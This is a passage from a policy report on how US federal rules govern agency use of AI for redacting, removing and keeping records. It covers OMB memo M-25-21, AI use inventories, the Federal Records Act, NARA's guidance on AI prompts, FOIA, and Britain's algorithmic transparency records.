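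An agency that decides a use on the memo's list is not high-impact must record that decision in writing and publish a summary of its reasons. The memo requires no such explanation for an unlisted use such as redaction, so Homeland Security could rate its FOIA redaction tool as not high-impact without publishing a justification.

### When a person approves the output

Most agencies that use AI on records promise that a person will make the final decision. OMB says that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", but also that a tool can be part of an important decision without being a principal basis for it. This leaves agencies a lot of discretion in deciding whether a tool is high-impact.

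According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) said in August 2026 that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a hiring decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. OPM added that human oversight alone doesn't take a tool out of the category, because the official's own review has to justify the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still avoid the safeguards.

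OPM's test would work quite well for redaction if someone applied it to what officers actually do. An officer would meet it by reading the page and working out why an exemption covers a name, but not by accepting every suggestion without reading the page. However, an agency has to classify a tool before using it, when nobody knows how carefully officers will read, and after the Glasgow experiment it needs evidence to assume that they will read carefully. If it makes that assumption anyway, it can rate the tool as not high-impact and skip the tests that might have shown the review to be careless.

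OPM was still interpreting M-25-21 in August 2026, and no successor seems to have appeared by early December.

### The seven required practices

An agency with a high-impact tool must follow seven minimum practices. The last column gives invented examples of how each practice might apply to software that proposes redactions.

| Practice | What OMB requires | Example for a redaction tool |
|---|---|---|
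| Testing before use | Tests that reflect expected real-world results, and a plan for the risks | Run the tool on records whose correct redactions are known |
| Impact assessment | A written account of purpose, data, likely harms and costs, with comments from an uninvolved reviewer and a signature accepting the risk | Compare its missed names with those of current staff |
| Monitoring | Repeated tests and periodic human review, where feasible | Check a random sample of released pages every month |
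| Training | Training and assessment for the people who operate the tool | Show officers which kinds of name it tends to miss |
| Human oversight | Suitable oversight, and a fail-safe when practicable | Hold back any page with handwriting that the tool can't read |
| Appeal | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Use the existing FOIA appeal |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Give requesters an address for reporting mistakes |

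The testing rule comes closest to requiring a measured error rate. An agency that can't see a vendor's code must still test the tool, for example by giving it documents and checking the results. But OMB doesn't specify how many documents to use, whether to measure precision or recall, or what result should stop a launch. An agency could test a redaction tool on 50 cleanly typed letters and learn almost nothing about how it handles bad scans.

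None of the seven practices requires a person to read each item before an agency removes it. "Suitable" oversight could mean checking a sample. An appeal would help a requester who received too little, but not someone whose address strangers have already copied. It is also unclear who could appeal the removal of a web page. Jennifer Cannon might have a claim over the missing story about her combat hours, but thousands of readers who might have wanted it would probably not count as "individuals affected".

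Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and were supposed to stop using any high-impact tool that did not comply. One of the two main exceptions is a waiver. A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

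The other way is to run a pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, though agencies should still follow the practices where they can. HHS calls its FOIA system a pilot, so the system might be exempt even if HHS rated it high-impact. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) would have more trouble calling its planned tool a pilot, because it expects the tool to cover at least 100,000 requests.

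### Inventories as a way to check

The public can learn about these decisions mainly from the AI use inventories that agencies publish each year. The 2025 inventories listed about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A journalist can use them to find out that a redaction tool exists and how the agency rated it, and then ask for its test results.

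Agencies rate such different shares of their AI uses as high-impact that they can't all be reading the definition in the same way. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that high-impact uses made up 59% of the inventory at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security. HHS listed only two among nearly 450. Some of the gap must reflect differences in the agencies' work, since using AI to summarise research papers, for example, poses little risk to anyone. But HHS is a health department, and health is one of the interests OMB's definition protects. FedScoop could not establish whether HHS had misclassified any of its uses.

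Homeland Security updated its inventory in July 2026, about three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes the changes:

- CBP downgraded an identity tool for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and erased its earlier answers about managing the risks.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It also deleted the answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress".
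- The Transportation Security Administration raised the rating of a screening tool, but marked the required appeal process as not applicable.
- ICE acknowledged that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called CBP's downgrade perhaps "the most troubling entry in the set", because the agency had done the work and then deleted the evidence. Bowman still gave Homeland Security credit for revising the list during the year, and thought the translation entry was a good disclosure except that it came so late. None of these tools redacts records, but the redaction tool appears in the same inventory, so its entry deserves the same caution.

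Outside reviewers have judged this department's inventories differently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that the January version contained the required information (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026). In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department and ICE had failed to meet even minimal transparency standards. Both could be right, because an agency can provide all the required information and still reveal very little. EconoTimes notes that the entries give little detail about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform. An earlier GAO review found that the department did not verify whether its entries were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity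 entries GAO examined was not.

Agencies can also unpublish entries in their AI inventories. In July 2026 The Christian Science Monitor reported that HHS had listed an AI immigration tool online and that the entry disappeared after the newspaper asked about it. EPIC's *A US agency listed an AI immigration tool online* (2026) quotes from the story, in which legal experts, including former agency officials, called the removal potentially illegal. Congress requires agencies to keep these inventories, so an agency can't drop an entry about a tool it still uses. It may correct a mistaken entry, but it should be able to explain the mistake. Someone who saves a copy of each inventory can at least detect such changes.

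### The Federal Records Act

The Federal Records Act protects records whatever tool an agency uses, including the AI tools that M-25-21 regulates. A record is information in any format that an agency makes or receives in its work and keeps, or should keep, as evidence of what it did or because the information is valuable. A CDC page on treating chlamydia easily qualifies. A duplicate of a photograph may not qualify if the original is safe in an official library, but the page that displayed it, with its headline and date, may be the only evidence of what the military told the public about the photograph.

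An agency can destroy a record only under a *schedule* approved by NARA. The schedule sets how long each type of record must be kept and whether it must eventually go to the archives. Suppose the schedule lets agencies destroy a certain kind of web page three years after it goes out of use. An agency that takes such a page down on 31 January 2025 must keep it until 31 January 2028. After that, it can lawfully delete the page, even if it took the page down by mistake, so a mistaken removal may become permanent.

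The Act also requires the head of an agency to tell the Archivist of the United States, who runs NARA, about any actual or threatened unlawful removal or destruction of records. "Removal" here means taking a record out of the government's custody, so taking a page off a website doesn't count if the agency keeps the file. The agency head must then work with the Archivist to start recovering the records through the Attorney General. If the agency head does nothing, the Archivist must ask the Attorney General to act and must inform Congress.

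Under the Federal Records Act, if a military unit deleted 200 photographs during the Pentagon's purge without saving them, and no records schedule allowed the deletion, the department would have to report the loss. It might recover some from the photographers or from public archives. If the unit saved all 200 but removed them from public view for no good reason, it would have complied fully with the Act. The Act doesn't regulate whether agencies have good reason to take material down, so it doesn't require them to check removals beforehand or count mistakes afterwards.

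Enforcement depends heavily on officials reporting themselves and one another. An opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes a lawsuit by American Oversight, a transparency group, over a Signal chat in which senior Trump administration officials coordinated strikes in Yemen. The group believed that the messages were federal records and that the app would delete them automatically. It sued the agency heads in the chat and Marco Rubio as acting Archivist. Rubio was also Secretary of State, so he ran one of the departments he was responsible for pressing to recover records.

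### Which parts of an AI removal an agency must keep

To find out why a page was removed, an investigator needs the page, the question someone asked the AI, its answer, and any human decision that followed. On 21 August 2026, the National Archives told agencies which of these count as federal records. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using AI does not "in and of itself" create a federal record. Whether the material becomes a record depends on what the agency then does with it, such as relying on it to make a decision, sharing it with other staff or putting it into an official system.

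In a hypothetical case, an analyst asks a commercial language model which of an agency's 10,000 web pages promote a forbidden subject. The model flags 800 pages and gives a reason for each. The analyst emails the list to a reviewer, who removes 300 pages and leaves 500 online. The guidance would probably apply as follows, though each agency makes its own decision.

| Material | A federal record? | Why |
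|---|---|---|
| Early prompts that the analyst tried and never saved or shared | Probably not | The analyst used them only for personal convenience |
| The final prompt, saved in the project folder | Yes | The agency saved it and used it for official business |
| The program that sent the pages to the model | Yes | Someone wrote it for the agency |
| The commercial language model | No | The agency neither made it nor significantly changed it |
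| The list of 800 flagged pages, with reasons | Yes | The analyst circulated it and the reviewer acted on it |
| The AI platform's automatic log of every query | Not by itself | It becomes a record if the agency captures and uses it, for example in an investigation |
| The reviewer's decisions on the 800 pages | Yes, if written down | They document what the agency decided |
| The 300 pages taken down | Yes | They were already records |

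The list of 800 pages is particularly valuable because comparing it with the 300 removals shows that the reviewer accepted only 37.5% of the flags, which is an estimate of the tool's precision. But an agency might decide that the list was an *intermediary* record, meaning one used to create a later record. NARA lets agencies destroy intermediary records as soon as the later one exists, so the agency could destroy this evidence of how often the tool was wrong once it had the list of 300.

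There is a good argument against destroying the list. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2017) described intermediary records as ones that "do not document significant decisions". The same schedule covers *transitory* records, which agencies generally need for less than 180 days. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* excludes from this category anything needed as evidence of decision-making. Since the list shows how the agency decided to remove 300 pages, it seems to belong in neither category. But the agency makes that judgement first, and outsiders may not learn of it until the list has been destroyed.

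The reviewer's decisions could be lost more easily. If the reviewer opens a flagged page, sees that it is harmless and moves on, the only trace may be in the platform's log. NARA does not treat a log as a record merely because the agency keeps it. A spreadsheet with a column for "keep" or "remove" would solve this with very little effort.

The model may also be impossible to examine later, because its vendor can change or retire it. An investigator who has the prompt but not the model's answers could rerun the prompt on a newer model and get different results. More should survive when an agency builds its own classifier, because the code and any copies of agency records used to train it are records. NARA's general schedules don't yet cover training data, so the agency would need specific approval before destroying it.

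### Would decisions become impossible to review?

Critics think the guidance lets agencies keep too little. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to record their AI interactions "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". In the humanities grants case, the judge could assess Justin Fox's ChatGPT exercise because the prompt and the answers had survived. If Fox had read the answers on a screen and typed out only a list of grants to cancel, the judge would have had much less to examine.

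NARA starts from the law's definition, under which information does not become a record "merely because it is made or received by a federal agency". Agencies have never had to keep every rough note, and NARA treats a prompt that nobody else sees in much the same way. In one of its examples, an employee asks an AI system some questions for a white paper, then changes topic and never uses the answers, which historians probably wouldn't need.

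The volume of prompts is also a practical argument for being selective. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that more than 3.4 million people across the government were using AI through its bulk purchasing deals in May 2026. If each entered ten prompts a week, agencies would have to store and sort about 1.8 billion prompts a year.

NARA is probably right about most prompts, and its guidance covers the most important ones if agencies apply it properly. A prompt that determines which pages are removed is part of a decision, and the Act separately requires agencies to document their decisions adequately. The guidance's weakness is that several of NARA's examples count as records only if someone has "captured and saved" them in an agency system, which gives an employee who would rather not leave evidence a reason not to save anything. Under the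 guidance, an agency also has not necessarily "received" information that a service such as ChatGPT passively retains.

NARA's other advice is stricter in places. Under NARA's *Records Basics*, a working draft falls outside the law only if nobody circulated it and it contains nothing unique. A carefully worded prompt that appears nowhere else might fail the second condition. In *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications*, NARA also reminds agencies doing business on apps such as Signal and WhatsApp that they can use automated tools to capture every message. An agency could do the same for any AI account it uses to remove pages or redact files, without keeping every employee's private experiments.

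NARA gives the example of FOIA searches, for which an agency "may determine" that staff must save their search prompts because the agency might later have to describe the search to a court. NARA leaves the choice to the agency and gives no similar example for prompts that propose redactions.

Even if an agency keeps a prompt, the public may not get to see it. FOIA covers only "agency records", which are records that an agency created or obtained and controls at the time of the request. National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* found no federal appeals court decision on ChatGPT conversations. In the closest precedent, an appeals court held that browser histories were not agency records because the agencies hadn't used or relied on them. An AI answer that staff used to make a decision should be more likely to qualify.

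Even when an agency preserves its AI records, it can invoke an exemption to withhold them. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development withheld more than 100 documents about how its DOGE team used AI to find regulations to change or eliminate. The department claimed that AI prompts and "deliberative AI input" were privileged. If courts accept that argument, an agency could keep a prompt for decades without a requester being able to read it, though a judge or an inspector general probably still could.

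### No maximum error rate

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for removing, withholding or redacting government documents. M-25-21 comes closest, because it requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level is appropriate. The National Archives (2025) requires human review for its own AI assistant without setting a limit on mistakes. HHS and the Cabinet Office chose their own figures, an "error rate" of below 5% and a limit of 1% respectively.

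A single legal limit on errors would be difficult to write, because a limit on wrong flags would encourage agencies to miss more, and a limit on missed names would encourage them to black out too much. OMB could more easily require each agency to state before a review which errors it will count and how many it will accept, then publish the results. M-25-21 already requires some of the necessary testing, but only for high-impact tools.

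### Britain's transparency records

British central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting them. The requirement is government policy, not an act of Parliament, and it has exemptions for matters such as national security. The standard form covers what the tool does, what data it uses, how people oversee it, how well it performs and what risks it carries.

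Britain's policy covers algorithmic tools in general, so it can apply to a weighted keyword filter. The Cabinet Office published a description of its deletion software under this policy, which lets historians read how the software works and what error rate the department estimated. Under M-25-21, an American agency could argue that similar software is not AI because people wrote its rules, and leave it out of the inventory.

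The British record still would not have required anyone to read a file before the Cabinet Office destroyed it. It also came out about 19 months after the first deletions, so a historian who spotted a flaw in the lexicon could help protect only later collections.
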